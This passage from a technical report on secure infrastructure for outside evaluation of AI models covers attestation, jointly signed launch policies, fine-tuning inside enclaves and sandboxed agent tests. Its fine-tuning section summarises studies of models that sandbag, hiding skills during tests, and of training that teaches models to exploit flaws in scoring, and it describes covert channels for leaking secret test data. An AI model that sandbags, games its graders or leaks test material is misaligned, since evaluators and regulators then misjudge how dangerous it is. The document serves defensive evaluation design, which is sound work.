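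Staff time is a more practical problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards and a dedicated contact person at each company, which would help with negotiations but not much with engineering. The Gemini pilot already needed more engineering than the project could take on, and an interface for activations would add to the work. Owners may also feel that their own tests are enough. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments complement internal processes but do not replace them, since internal teams know their systems best. It also acknowledges that outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge, so its position gives owners little reason to refuse them access.

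Evaluators could instead work at the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluations are common in industries such as nuclear power, but that most outside evaluations of AI have not included access to developers' live internal systems. On-site evaluators could examine a company's safeguards and working practices, which they cannot see through a query interface. But if they ran their tests on the company's computers, the tests would lose the secrecy that the enclave is meant to provide. On-site work therefore seems best for checking the company, and the enclave for running secret tests on the model.

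*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can help provide it. It also notes a gap between what is possible and what has been done. A sensible first step would be to give the confined harness the model's text output, raw reasoning and a few probe scores. Evaluators could then look for unstated awareness of being tested, and the owner would not have to release full logits or activations.

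## Mutual attestation and the jointly agreed launch policy

The limits on the query interface work only if the right monitor and guards enforce them. An owner who sends the weights to a machine with a different guard has no protection, and neither does an evaluator who sends prompts to one. Before either party releases a secret, both need evidence that the machine is running the system they agreed on.

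### Who checks the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a common vocabulary for attestation. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define five roles that fit an evaluation as follows:

| Role | Task | In an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The enclave |
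| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware behind the evidence | Chip makers such as AMD and Intel |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever builds the monitor and guards |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements | Software that each party chooses |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's result | The owner and the evaluator, separately |

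Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to connect these roles. In the *passport* model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and receives a result it can show to any number of relying parties. In the *background-check* model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier.

With a passport, one verifier's check could serve both parties, which would save effort, but both would have to trust that verifier. In the Gemini pilots, the verifier belonged to Google. Each party can instead act as its own verifier, which is safer when they distrust each other. To do so, it builds the monitor from source, calculates the expected measurement and checks the chip maker's signature.

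The evidence can be sensitive too. *SRAS* (2024) warns that a relying party shared by a group learns the identity of every member's enclave, which a member with secret intellectual property may not want to disclose. Birkholz and colleagues note that when two systems attest to each other, one side's evidence usually has to be safe to show to a party it does not yet trust for the exchange to start. In an evaluation, the first evidence can be limited to the monitor, the guards and the launch policy, all of which both parties have already read.

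### Releasing keys only after the check

Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that sells devices containing a secret machine learning model. The manufacturer's server sends the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after the device passes attestation. Cloud services can work the same way. Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes a key service that checks evidence from Intel TDX or Amazon's Nitro before sending keys.

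Sending a key is more practical than sending the weights, since a terabyte can take hours to copy and a key is only a few dozen bytes. An evaluation could proceed like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and serving code and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with the prompts, answer keys and harness. Each party keeps its own key.
2. The enclave starts, loads the launch policy and creates a new key pair.
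3. Each party sends the enclave a fresh random number and receives an attestation report and a signed copy of the policy.
4. Each party compares these with what it expects and also checks the GPU's report. If everything matches, it encrypts its key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
5. When the enclave has both keys, it decrypts the files and starts the test.

Neither party risks much by sending its key first. The key goes to the enclave, not to the other party, and the enclave waits for the second key before doing anything. If the other party backs out, the first party loses some time.

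### The Commitment Manifest

Thijsman and colleagues built the most complete example of such a policy for their two-way confidential VM, or 2cVM. Their *Commitment Manifest* is a text file that both people and programs can read. It lists the participants and the programs and data each one supplies. It also specifies how the programs connect, which data each program may read, which outputs it may produce, and who receives those outputs.

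A program inside the VM, the *attestation agent*, enforces the manifest:

1. **Lock.** One participant sends the agreed manifest to the agent. The agent stores it and rejects any later manifest until somebody resets the VM.
2. **Attestation.** A participant sends a random number $n$. The agent creates a key pair, if it has not already done so, and asks the chip for a report.
3. **Admission.** The participants submit their programs and data. The agent holds each program in quarantine while it checks which outside resources the program requests, such as file access. If the requests do not match the manifest, the agent discards the program.
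4. **Composition.** Once everything has arrived, the agent joins the programs together as the manifest describes and runs the result.
5. **Delivery.** When a participant asks for the results, the agent returns only the outputs that the manifest assigns to that participant.

The report in step 2 is

$$\rho = \text{Attest}(\mu, H(pk), n),$$

where $\mu$ is the launch measurement, $pk$ is the agent's public key and $H$ is a hash function. The agent signs the manifest with the matching private key and sends it along with the report.

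The chip attests to the launch measurement and the public key, and the agent uses the private key to attest to the manifest, which the chip never processes. A participant who has read the agent's source code and checked $\mu$ can therefore conclude that the manifest will stay in force until the VM shuts down or resets. Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms offer a weaker assurance, according to Thijsman and colleagues. The clean rooms keep their policy in an outside governance service, where participants or administrators can vote to change it.

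The cost depends mainly on WebAssembly, the language sandbox that separates the programs:

| Task | Confidential VM alone | WebAssembly alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 0.8% slower | 5.4% slower | 6.2% slower |
| Database inserts and random lookups | About 3% slower | About 2 times slower | About 2 times slower |
| Reading a whole database table in order | About 3% slower | About 1.5 times slower | About 1.5 times slower |
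| Recognising handwritten digits | 20.4% slower | 12.1% slower | 14.4% slower |

WebAssembly barely slows programs that read memory in order, but it is much slower when each address depends on the last value read. In a test made up only of such reads, delays reached about 13 times normal once the data no longer fitted in the processor's caches. WebAssembly also lacks some arithmetic shortcuts. An ordinary program using those shortcuts recognised the digits in 1.49 seconds inside a confidential VM, compared with 2.75 seconds for the WebAssembly version.

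The tests used no GPU, so they provide little evidence about serving code. But the manifest does not depend on WebAssembly, so it could also govern hardware-isolated compartments. Attestation takes about 4.4 milliseconds per request, which is negligible for two parties.

### What the prototype leaves out

The 2cVM prototype does not encrypt its connections, so anyone on the network could read the weights in transit. Thijsman and colleagues would fix this with RA-TLS, which adds attestation to the encrypted connections that websites use. RA-TLS would need a fresh certificate for every connection, and most web servers cannot yet create these.

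The prototype also accepts whatever name a participant gives, so a dishonest host could impersonate the evaluator. The host could start a genuine 2cVM, lock the agreed manifest and wait for the owner to submit the weights. All the owner's checks would succeed. The host could then submit its own harness in the evaluator's name, query the model and collect the results. GroupTEE, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, addresses the problem of identity by combining attestation with certificates that identify the participants.

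The launch measurement has another gap because the prototype does not collect evidence from virtual TPMs. Many operating systems use a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, to measure programs that load after the kernel. On such a system, the processor's report would not cover the attestation agent, so the agent's signature on the manifest would prove little.

WebAssembly also currently lets only one program in a composition have a given interface, such as file access. This would be a problem for an evaluation, because the serving code needs to read the model's weights and the harness needs to write its results. Thijsman and colleagues expect the next version of the interface standard to remove the limit, and a tool can already work around it.

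### An example policy

A policy for a simple evaluation might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Parties | The public keys of the owner and the evaluator |
| Platform | Measurements of the firmware, monitor and guards; oldest acceptable firmware version |
| Serving component | From the owner; hashes of the code and weights; no files or network once the test starts |
| Harness component | From the evaluator; hashes of the code, prompts and answer keys; may write one results file |
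| Channel | Between the harness and the serving component, through a guard; at most 10,000 prompts |
| Output | 100 scores from 0.0 to 100.0, to the evaluator |
| Duration | One run of at most 24 hours |

The hashes and public keys are additions to 2cVM's design. As Thijsman and colleagues describe it, the manifest restricts what a program can access but does not record the program's hash, so the owner could substitute different serving code that requests the same resources.

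Both parties sign the policy and keep a copy. During attestation, each compares the enclave's version with its own copy before releasing a key. Either party would notice any edit, but the one that made it has no reason to complain, so the other party's check is the one that matters:

| Change | Caught by | How |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's serving component gains network access in the policy | Evaluator | The policy differs from the signed copy |
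| The policy gains a second output containing the model's activations | Owner | The policy differs from the signed copy |
| The host starts a monitor that ignores the policy | Both parties | The launch measurement is wrong |
| The host resends a report from an earlier, honest run | Both parties | The random number is wrong |
| The owner submits different weights or serving code | Monitor | The hash is wrong |
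| An impostor submits a harness in the evaluator's name | Monitor | The signature and hash are wrong |
| The owner chose dishonest serving code before signing | Nobody | Everything matches |

The checks also cannot correct a bad agreement. If the owner signs a policy that allows a results file of one gigabyte instead of 100 scores, every measurement and signature will still be correct even if the harness copies part of the model into that file.

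### What a hash of secret code proves

No check detects the last change in the table, because a hash proves only that code is unchanged. A hash is still useful for comparing tests. If a model scores higher in June than in March on the same questions, and the serving code's hash is the same, the evaluator can rule out new serving software as the reason.

With the serving code confined, the evaluator's main remaining worry is whether the answers are genuine. Somebody other than the owner has to read the source code to settle that.

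A *trusted rebuilder*, an organisation that both parties accept, could read the owner's source code under a confidentiality agreement, compile it and confirm that the result has the hash in the policy. Apache Teaclave's *Mutual Attestation* describes a similar role in an open-source enclave platform, where auditors trusted by all participants examine both the source code and the compiled programs. Rebuilding works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same hash, and outsiders could not achieve this with the operating system in the Gemini pilots.

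The owner may object that anyone who rebuilds the code sees what the owner wanted to hide. Escrow would reveal less. The owner deposits the source code with a neutral organisation, which opens it and investigates only if a dispute arises, for instance because the model on sale readily answers questions that it refused in the test. Escrow deters cheating but does not prevent it, and a regulator may already have relied on the test result by the time the organisation opens the deposit.

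An owner could also deposit the wrong source. To catch this, the escrow organisation could compile the deposit in a separate enclave and check the hash without anyone reading the code. Escrow with this check seems a fair compromise for a routine test, but a government deciding whether to allow the release of a dangerous model would have good reason to insist on a rebuilder.

If the serving code contains an unmodified public program, the evaluator could identify it from its hash by hashing every public version until one matched. The owner can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each file before hashing it and giving the strings only to the monitor. Reusing the strings in later tests would keep the hashes comparable.

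### Programs that contain each other's hashes

If the serving code and the harness run on separate machines, each confidential VM has to verify the other before they exchange anything. Writing each VM's measurement into the other doesn't work, because adding the harness's measurement to the serving VM changes the serving VM's measurement. Writing that new value into the harness then changes the harness's measurement, so the value stored in the serving VM is wrong.

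*MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2022) solves this problem by using the fact that a hash function reads a file from beginning to end, updating an intermediate value as it goes. Anyone who has the intermediate value at some point and the rest of the file can compute the final hash without seeing the first part.

Suppose a toy hash starts at 0. For each number in a file, it multiplies the current value by 3, adds the number and keeps the last two digits.

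1. The serving code consists of the numbers 4 and 7, which give an intermediate value of 19. The harness consists of 5 and 2, which give 17.
2. Both developers add the same list, "19, 17", to the end of their programs.
3. The serving code's full measurement is now 45, and the harness's is 27.
4. To work out the harness's measurement, the serving code takes 17 from its own copy of the list and continues the calculation through 19 and 17. This gives 70 and then 27, which is correct.

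Neither program contains the other's final measurement, so there is no circle. In general, if $h_j$ is the intermediate value for program $j$ and $T = h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_N$ is the shared list, the measurement of program $j$ is

$$m_j = F(h_j, T),$$

where $F$ continues the hash from $h_j$ through $T$.

Chen and Zhang tested this on Intel's SGX. A one-page (4 KB) list had room for 85 enclaves, and computing a measurement took about 22 microseconds on a laptop. Because the list has to load last, they modified the enclave loader, but they also describe a version that doesn't need this change. They expect the method to work on AMD's SEV. It should also work with the registers in Intel's TDX, because each new register value is a hash of the old value and the added data.

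In *πRA*, Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese proved the method secure in a formal model but found that an attacker can run extra copies of the genuine programs, which Chen and Zhang had not mentioned. A measurement confirms that a program is a genuine harness, but not that it is the only one running.

Extra copies could defeat a leakage budget, because each guard would count only the results of its own run. The owner can prevent this by releasing the key to the weights only once for each agreed run.

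An evaluation can avoid the circular dependency more simply, because the parties need a launch policy anyway. Each VM starts with a public monitor and loads the policy afterwards. The policy is not part of either VM's launch measurement, so listing both measurements in it does not change either measurement. The monitors then check each other's reports and confirm that they have loaded the same policy. Lanckriet and colleagues describe a related scheme, Decent, in which enclaves exchange their lists and check that they match.

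In Chen and Zhang's method, the list is part of the measurement, so nobody has to trust a program to load it correctly. This advantage matters less in an evaluation, where both parties already have to trust the monitor. The method makes updates harder, because changing one program means rebuilding all the others. Chen and Zhang consider this appropriate, since the other developers should inspect the new version before trusting it.

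### Changes after launch

A launch measurement describes the software when it starts. Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *EXIA*, point out that an attacker can corrupt a program's memory later without changing this measurement. Suppose a guard reserves 32 kilobytes for each prompt and stores its limit on the size of the results in the memory next to it. If a bug allows a longer prompt to overwrite that memory, a dishonest evaluator could use such a prompt to remove the limit. If the owner then asked for a new attestation report, the report would still show the original measurement.

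Trask, Messing and colleagues conjecture in *Double Blind Evals* that tampering would halt the instance. This is plausible if the host tries to alter the VM's memory from outside, because the hardware can detect or block the attempt. But the VM would keep running if the tampering came from inside, because the processor cannot distinguish a corrupted guard from an intact one when either writes to its own memory. It would also keep running if an administrator logged in after attestation and changed the code, or if the system loaded an altered configuration file, as in the flaw that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system.

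The monitor can block some of these changes by refusing remote logins and checking the hash of every program before it runs. Memory corruption is harder to detect because it requires no new program. Huang and colleagues therefore measure everything that enters the application. A more privileged program, which the application cannot alter, hashes each input into a running record. The user calculates a record in the same way from the inputs they sent. If the two records differ, someone has added, changed or reordered an input, and the user should not trust the answer.

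This added 0.47% to the training time of a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It slowed inference for two small image-recognition models by between 0.5% and 18.3%, depending on the model and batch size.

The current version requires the user to know every input. In an evaluation, neither party knows both the prompts and the weights, so the monitor would have to keep a separate record for each party. A bigger difficulty is that Huang and colleagues designed the system to catch a dishonest host. An evaluator who sends a malicious prompt knows what they sent, so their record will match. The owner's best protection against this attack is a guard small enough to check thoroughly, preferably written in a programming language that prevents such overwriting.

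### Who can update, restart or stop the system

Nobody should be able to update the software during a test. A new monitor changes the launch measurement and new serving code changes the policy, so either one requires new signatures and a new VM. This is inconvenient if somebody discovers a security flaw the night before a test, but an emergency exception would let whoever controlled it install anything.

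The host can still update the firmware beneath the VM. Thijsman and colleagues note that an update could change the attestation result after participants have received data, when nobody can take the data back. The parties should therefore check the firmware version immediately before releasing their keys, and the host should not update the firmware until the test ends.

The 2cVM prototype cannot recover from a failure during a run, so the machine's provider should destroy the VM and the participants have to start again. A new VM has a new key pair and needs both parties' keys again, so each party can count the attempts or refuse another one. However, the model owner then learns that the test failed and roughly when, so dishonest serving code could crash deliberately to leak information about the prompts.

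If only the serving code crashes, the monitor can restart it inside the existing VM without telling the owner, up to a limit set in the policy. If the whole VM fails, the parties must release their keys again. The evaluator can wait until a prearranged time to request another attempt, so that the owner does not learn exactly when the failure happened.

The host can stop the system at any time. Thijsman and colleagues do not try to prevent this, because a shutdown destroys the data in memory without revealing it. But an owner that is also the host could stop a test it expected to go badly. With an independent host, the owner could not do this, but it could still refuse to release its key for another attempt. The evaluator's key server records every run it unlocks, so the evaluator can at least report how many ended without a result.

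## Fine-tuning the model across the boundary

A harness that only sends prompts measures what the model does when asked, which may be less than it can do. The model may refuse, it may have learned in training to hide a skill, or nobody may have tried hard enough to get its best performance on the task. Evaluators therefore also ask for *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give a more reliable upper limit on a model's abilities. Fine-tuning is also the realistic test for a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing such a release should include the ways a malicious user could modify it.

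### What training brings out

A method for finding a model's hidden skills is hard to judge unless we already know what those skills are. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

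Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability when the task was to write a long answer, such as a computer program. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own attempts, often worked even without good demonstrations. Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations fell short however many there were, which could be a problem when a model is better at a dangerous task than any human who could demonstrate it.

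In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested the method against a red team. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their true ability in tests, and a blue team had to find those two. After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and activation probes, the blue team had classified one model correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

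Training on one correct answer from the affected test fully restored the hidden skills of both sandbagging models. The blue team still missed one of them because it had no time to set up training for the only test on which that model underperformed. The team also continued to suspect an honest model, whose score on a science test had risen by 10 percentage points after training.

The false alarm matters less for measurement, because an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model can become doesn't need to know whether it was hiding anything. A bigger worry is that training can teach the model to pass the particular test. After seeing one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models won nearly every game, because their opponent always played the same way. The evaluator has to keep the test questions separate from the training examples, but the two can't be very different, because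 training on other tasks did almost nothing to bring out the skill in the sandbagger that hid only one. The training examples will therefore resemble the secret test and need the same protection.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studies models that are more capable than their teachers. Fine-tuning a model on a weaker model's answers stopped it from deliberately underperforming, and reinforcement learning then restored the rest of its ability. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. The combination worked only if the model couldn't tell training from ordinary use. The Decoder points out that the tasks were short and that sandbagging instilled by researchers may be shallower than sandbagging a model develops by itself.

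A newer method edits a model's activations and makes no new weights. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King used it on eleven password-locked models and recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning. But the right edit depends on how the model learned to underperform, which an evaluator may not know. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* still described supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct demonstrations, as the most widely adopted method.

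OpenAI ran a much larger test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero, and then trained it for biology and cybersecurity. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned model exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. In cybersecurity, training on 264 practice challenges made no clear difference, probably because the released model never refused those tasks and already had extensive training in using tools, which left little ability to bring out. On average, the tuned models scored below OpenAI's o3.

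Nobody outside OpenAI repeated this work. The company considered it too resource-intensive to duplicate and had outside assessors spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results. Assessors who wanted to do the training themselves would need access to the model and a way to get their training examples to it.

### A model that neither party may keep

Unlike answering a prompt, training changes the weights. The owner's secret training code takes the weights, labelled $\{M\}$, and the evaluator's examples, labelled $\{E\}$, and produces new weights labelled $\{M, E\}$.

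The tuned weights should never leave the enclave. A model that has trained many times on one transcript can probably recite it, so an owner who kept the weights could recover the evaluator's examples. An evaluator who kept the weights would have the owner's model, possibly without its safeguards. The tuned weights may also be more dangerous than anything the owner would release, and Wallace and colleagues did not publish their own tuned weights.

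### The owner's training service

The AI company Thinking Machines sells a training service whose design would suit an evaluation. As Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains, the customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and calls a few fixed functions, while the service handles the GPUs. With the harness as the customer and the owner's compartment as the service, training would go like this:

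1. The harness sends a batch of examples and chooses a *loss function*, the formula that measures the model's errors, from a fixed list.
2. The owner's code runs the model on the batch and calculates how each weight should change. It returns the log-probability that the model gave to each correct token.
3. The harness sets the size of the update, and the owner's code changes the weights.
4. After enough rounds, the harness sends its test prompts to the tuned model.

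The owner's code can read every example and needs the same confinement as serving code. The harness can read neither the weights nor the training code. Thinking Machines' commercial *TrainingClient* includes a function that exports the trained weights and others that save them to permanent storage, and an evaluation would have to remove these functions.

The harness could obtain the log-probability of any token, because it sets which tokens count as correct and could send the same text repeatedly with different "correct" tokens. For a model with a hidden width of 8,192, about 67 million values (8,193 tokens for each of 8,193 texts) would be enough to find the width by Carlini and colleagues' method. The guard can prevent this by returning only the average loss for each large batch, which is enough to monitor ordinary fine-tuning.

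A dishonest evaluator could also train the model to repeat confidential instructions that it normally withholds. The owner can leave those instructions out of the copy used for training.

### An adapter under joint control

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change the original weights. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), each large matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices:

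$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. Here $r is the *rank*, and the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ together form the *adapter*. Thinking Machines trains only adapters, including for models with more than a trillion parameters.

Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with four matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 and three of 8,192 by 28,672. That makes 78 billion weights. An adapter of rank 16 for all of them has

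$$80 \times 16 \times \big[4(8{,}192 + 8{,}192) + 3(8{,}192 + 28{,}672)\big] \approx 225 \text{ million}$$

numbers, or 0.3% as many. Adam, a common training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every number it trains. With those at four bytes each and everything else at two, the memory needed is:

| | Full fine-tuning | Adapter of rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 156 GB | 156 GB |
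| Adapter | None | 0.45 GB |
| Gradients | 156 GB | 0.45 GB |
| Running averages | 623 GB | 1.8 GB |
| Total, before working data | 934 GB | 158 GB |

Full fine-tuning would nearly fill a server with eight H200 GPUs, while the adapter might need only two of them.

The adapter is small enough for a separate compartment to look after, running only code that both parties have read:

1. The owner's code trains the adapter on the evaluator's examples.
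2. The joint compartment takes the adapter, checks its size and shape, and encrypts it.
3. The monitor shuts down the owner's compartment, resets the GPUs and starts a fresh copy with the original weights.
4. The joint compartment passes the adapter to the fresh copy, and the test begins.

The restart erases anything else the training code had stored. The adapter still has to be on the owner's GPUs during the test, because doing its share of the arithmetic in the joint compartment would require moving roughly 24 megabytes across the boundary for every token.

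Neither party should receive the adapter. At 450 megabytes, it could hold 10,000 two-kilobyte prompts more than twenty times over, so malicious training code could hide every example in it. An evaluator could also work out the model's width and number of layers from the adapter's dimensions alone.

A lower-rank adapter leaves less room for hidden data and may not weaken the test. Thinking Machines reports that adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at low ranks, although they do worse if they cover only some of the matrices. *Structure Over Scale* found that raising the rank too far can make reinforcement learning fail irrecoverably.

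### The evaluator's own loss function

The list of loss functions may not include the one an evaluator needs, and a custom function may be secret. Charnock and colleagues count training with a custom loss as white-box access and access to log-probabilities as grey-box. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes a way to train with a custom loss using only log-probabilities.

Let $p_i$ be the log-probability of the $i$-th correct token and $\theta$ the model's weights. The secret loss is some function $\ell(p_1, \dots, p_n)$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

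$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i g_i \nabla_\theta p_i, \quad \text{where } g_i = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}.$$

The harness can calculate each $g_i$ without the weights, and the owner's code can calculate the rest without knowing $\ell$:

1. The owner's code runs the examples and returns the values $p_i$.
2. The harness calculates its loss and sends back the values $g_i$.
3. The owner's code runs the examples again with the simple loss $\sum_i g_i p_i$, treating each $g_i$ as a constant. This gives exactly the right gradient.

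The extra run raises the amount of computation by half and can triple the time.

In reinforcement learning, the harness collects the model's answers, grades them in its own compartment, and sends back a number for each token that makes the model more or less likely to produce that token again. The grading code never leaves the harness, but the owner's code can use these numbers to identify which answers scored well. After thousands of answers, it could infer much of what the grader rewards. Confinement has to stop the code from passing that information to the owner.

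In this arrangement, the guard can't return only averages, because the harness needs a log-probability for each token. The guard can instead refuse to score the same text against many different tokens. A loss that depends on the model's activations would expose much more, because the harness would have to receive those activations.

### Checking that the training happened

An owner who wanted a low score could skip the training or make the updates too small to matter. The evaluator could hide a nonsense fact among the examples and ask the tuned model about it afterwards. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, object that an earlier check of this kind, which plants a backdoor in the training data, catches only a provider who skips the training altogether. Their own system, AFTune, checks samples of the calculation:

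1. The owner's software divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps.
2. It stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the evaluator.
3. After the training, the evaluator chooses some blocks at random.
4. An enclave recalculates those blocks and compares the results with the stored ones, allowing for rounding. The evaluator learns only whether they match.

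For a 14-billion-parameter model, this made training 11% to 28% slower and took 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 examples. Recalculating one block took 30 seconds to two minutes.

If the owner tampers with 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the evaluator checks 10, the chance of catching it is about $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$. If the owner tampers with only one block, the chance is 1%. But such limited tampering would probably achieve little here, because when a single demonstration can unlock a skill, the owner would have to spoil most of the run.

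AFTune needs a trusted hash of the original weights, which the launch policy already contains. It also needs code for the owner's layers. If the evaluator can't read that code, a match shows only that the same code gave the same result twice, so a trusted rebuilder would have to examine it. AFTune doesn't hide the examples from the provider, because the training runs on ordinary GPUs outside the enclave, so an evaluation would have to do the recording inside the owner's confined compartment.

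Two of the arrangements allow checks that take less work. If the adapter is separate, the evaluator can run the test with and without it and see whether the results differ. When the harness supplies its own loss function, it can check whether the tokens that function favors become more likely. Code written to deceive could fake both results, but an accidental error, such as an update that never reached the weights, would be obvious.

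### Citadel++: secret training code on other people's data

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, built a system for a very similar problem. A biotech company may have a secret model and secret training code but need patient data from several hospitals, which won't show it their records. Their system, Citadel++, runs the company's code on the hospitals' data without anyone reading either:

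1. Everyone uploads encrypted files and gives the keys to a key service in an enclave. The service releases the keys to components that pass attestation, then discards its own copies.
2. In one confidential VM per hospital, the company's code calculates gradients from the records. It runs in a sandbox without network access and can communicate only with the trusted program that started it.
3. The trusted program adds random noise to the gradients, which Chen and colleagues call a *privacy barrier*.
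4. In another VM, more of the company's code combines the noisy gradients and updates the model.

The sandbox starts a new process with a clean file system for every training step, so the code cannot accumulate records. This added 44.3% to the training time of a tiny model that recognises handwritten digits, but only 3.6% for RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model. The sandbox doesn't slow the calculations, which take up more of the training time in larger models. Across all tests, the overhead ranged from 1.9% to 56.2%. Using an H100 GPU in confidential mode cut the time to calculate RoBERTa's gradients by 94% compared with 12 virtual processor cores.

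The sandbox and the key service would both be useful with the evaluator in the hospitals' place. Discarding the keys prevents the owner from secretly repeating the training on the same examples. But restarting the process for every step would be far too slow with 156 gigabytes of weights. A single reset after the whole run is more realistic, as with Ryoan.

The privacy barrier does not carry over. It protects individual patients because the company wants to use the trained model afterwards, whereas in an evaluation nobody keeps the model. The noise would also defeat the purpose of the training. The barrier provides *differential privacy*, which means that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$,

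$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the training process and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the strength of the protection. Suppose the evaluator has one demonstration, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible. If a dangerous skill would appear 1% of the time without the demonstration, it can appear at most 2.7% of the time with it. A method that limits the influence of every example can't also let a single example unlock a hidden skill.

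Two of Citadel++'s assumptions are also too optimistic for an evaluation. The sandbox relies on the Linux kernel, so a kernel bug could let the owner's code escape, though Chen and colleagues note that AMD's privilege levels could strengthen the sandbox. Their threat model also excludes covert channels, which dishonest training code could use to signal the examples to the owner. IOValve would close the network-timing channel while slowing things down only slightly, but it would not hide changes in power use.

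### Destroying the tuned weights

Thinking Machines lets customers set an expiry time of one hour to ten years for saved weights, but customers have to trust the company to delete the weights. In an enclave, the weights can stay in memory, so the shutdown and GPU reset that end every test also destroy them.

A long training run needs checkpoints in case something crashes. The monitor can encrypt them with a key that exists only in its memory, so they become unreadable when the monitor's VM shuts down. This also means that training has to start again if the monitor crashes.

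The parties may want to keep an adapter for a later test, for instance to compare two versions of the serving software. They can encrypt it with a key $K = K_M \oplus K_E$, the bitwise XOR of a random string $K_M$ held by the owner and a string $K_E$ held by the evaluator. Neither string alone reveals anything about $K$. Either party can make the adapter permanently unreadable by deleting its own string, as long as every enclave that has held the full key or the decrypted adapter has shut down.

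When fine-tuning uses a custom loss function, the harness also holds log-probabilities and answers from the tuned model. The monitor should erase these too when the run ends, and release only the agreed scores.

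## Running agent tests beside the model without a network

An *agent test* gives the model a task and tools, such as a command line, a file system or a web browser. For example, to test whether a model can break into a company's computers, the evaluator builds an imitation network, hides a secret string called a *flag* on one of the machines and asks the model to retrieve it. Security specialists call this a capture-the-flag challenge.

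In an agent test, the model becomes a third party that nobody can fully trust. It holds no secrets that must be kept from the owner or the evaluator, but it can run programs that may do things neither of them wanted.

### A separate compartment for the tools

The harness contains the answer keys and the scoring code. If the model's commands ran there, they could read the answers or change the score. A dishonest owner could train the model to search for the evaluator's files. The model's tools therefore need to run in a third compartment, which can exchange messages only with the harness.

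The evaluator should control this compartment, because the imitation network is part of the secret test. The owner's serving code will receive whatever the model looks at, since the results of each command go into the model's next prompt. But if the model explores only three machines out of twenty, the contents of the other seventeen stay secret.

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, already works much like this. As *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. The toolkit has three plug-ins. Docker Compose runs small groups of containers, Kubernetes runs larger environments that grow and shrink as needed, and Proxmox runs full virtual machines for high-risk tests. A guide helps evaluators choose how tightly to restrict the model's tools and its access to the host system and the network. CAISI, METR and Apollo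 Research have adopted the sandboxes, so several leading evaluators would not have to redesign their harnesses.

UK AISI's documentation says developers can connect Inspect to their own models and sandboxes. An evaluator could write one connection that sends prompts to the guard and another that sends commands to the tool compartment. The launch policy should rule out Inspect's "local" option, which runs tool code on the same machine as the harness.

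### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the model wants to list the files in a folder on one of the target machines:

| Step | Boundary | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness to serving code, through the guard | The task and a description of each tool |
| 2 | Serving code to harness, through the guard | The name of a tool and the command to run |
| 3 | Harness to tool compartment | The command and a time limit |
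| 4 | Tool compartment to harness | The list of files and a code for success or failure |
| 5 | Harness to serving code, through the guard | The conversation so far, with the list of files added |

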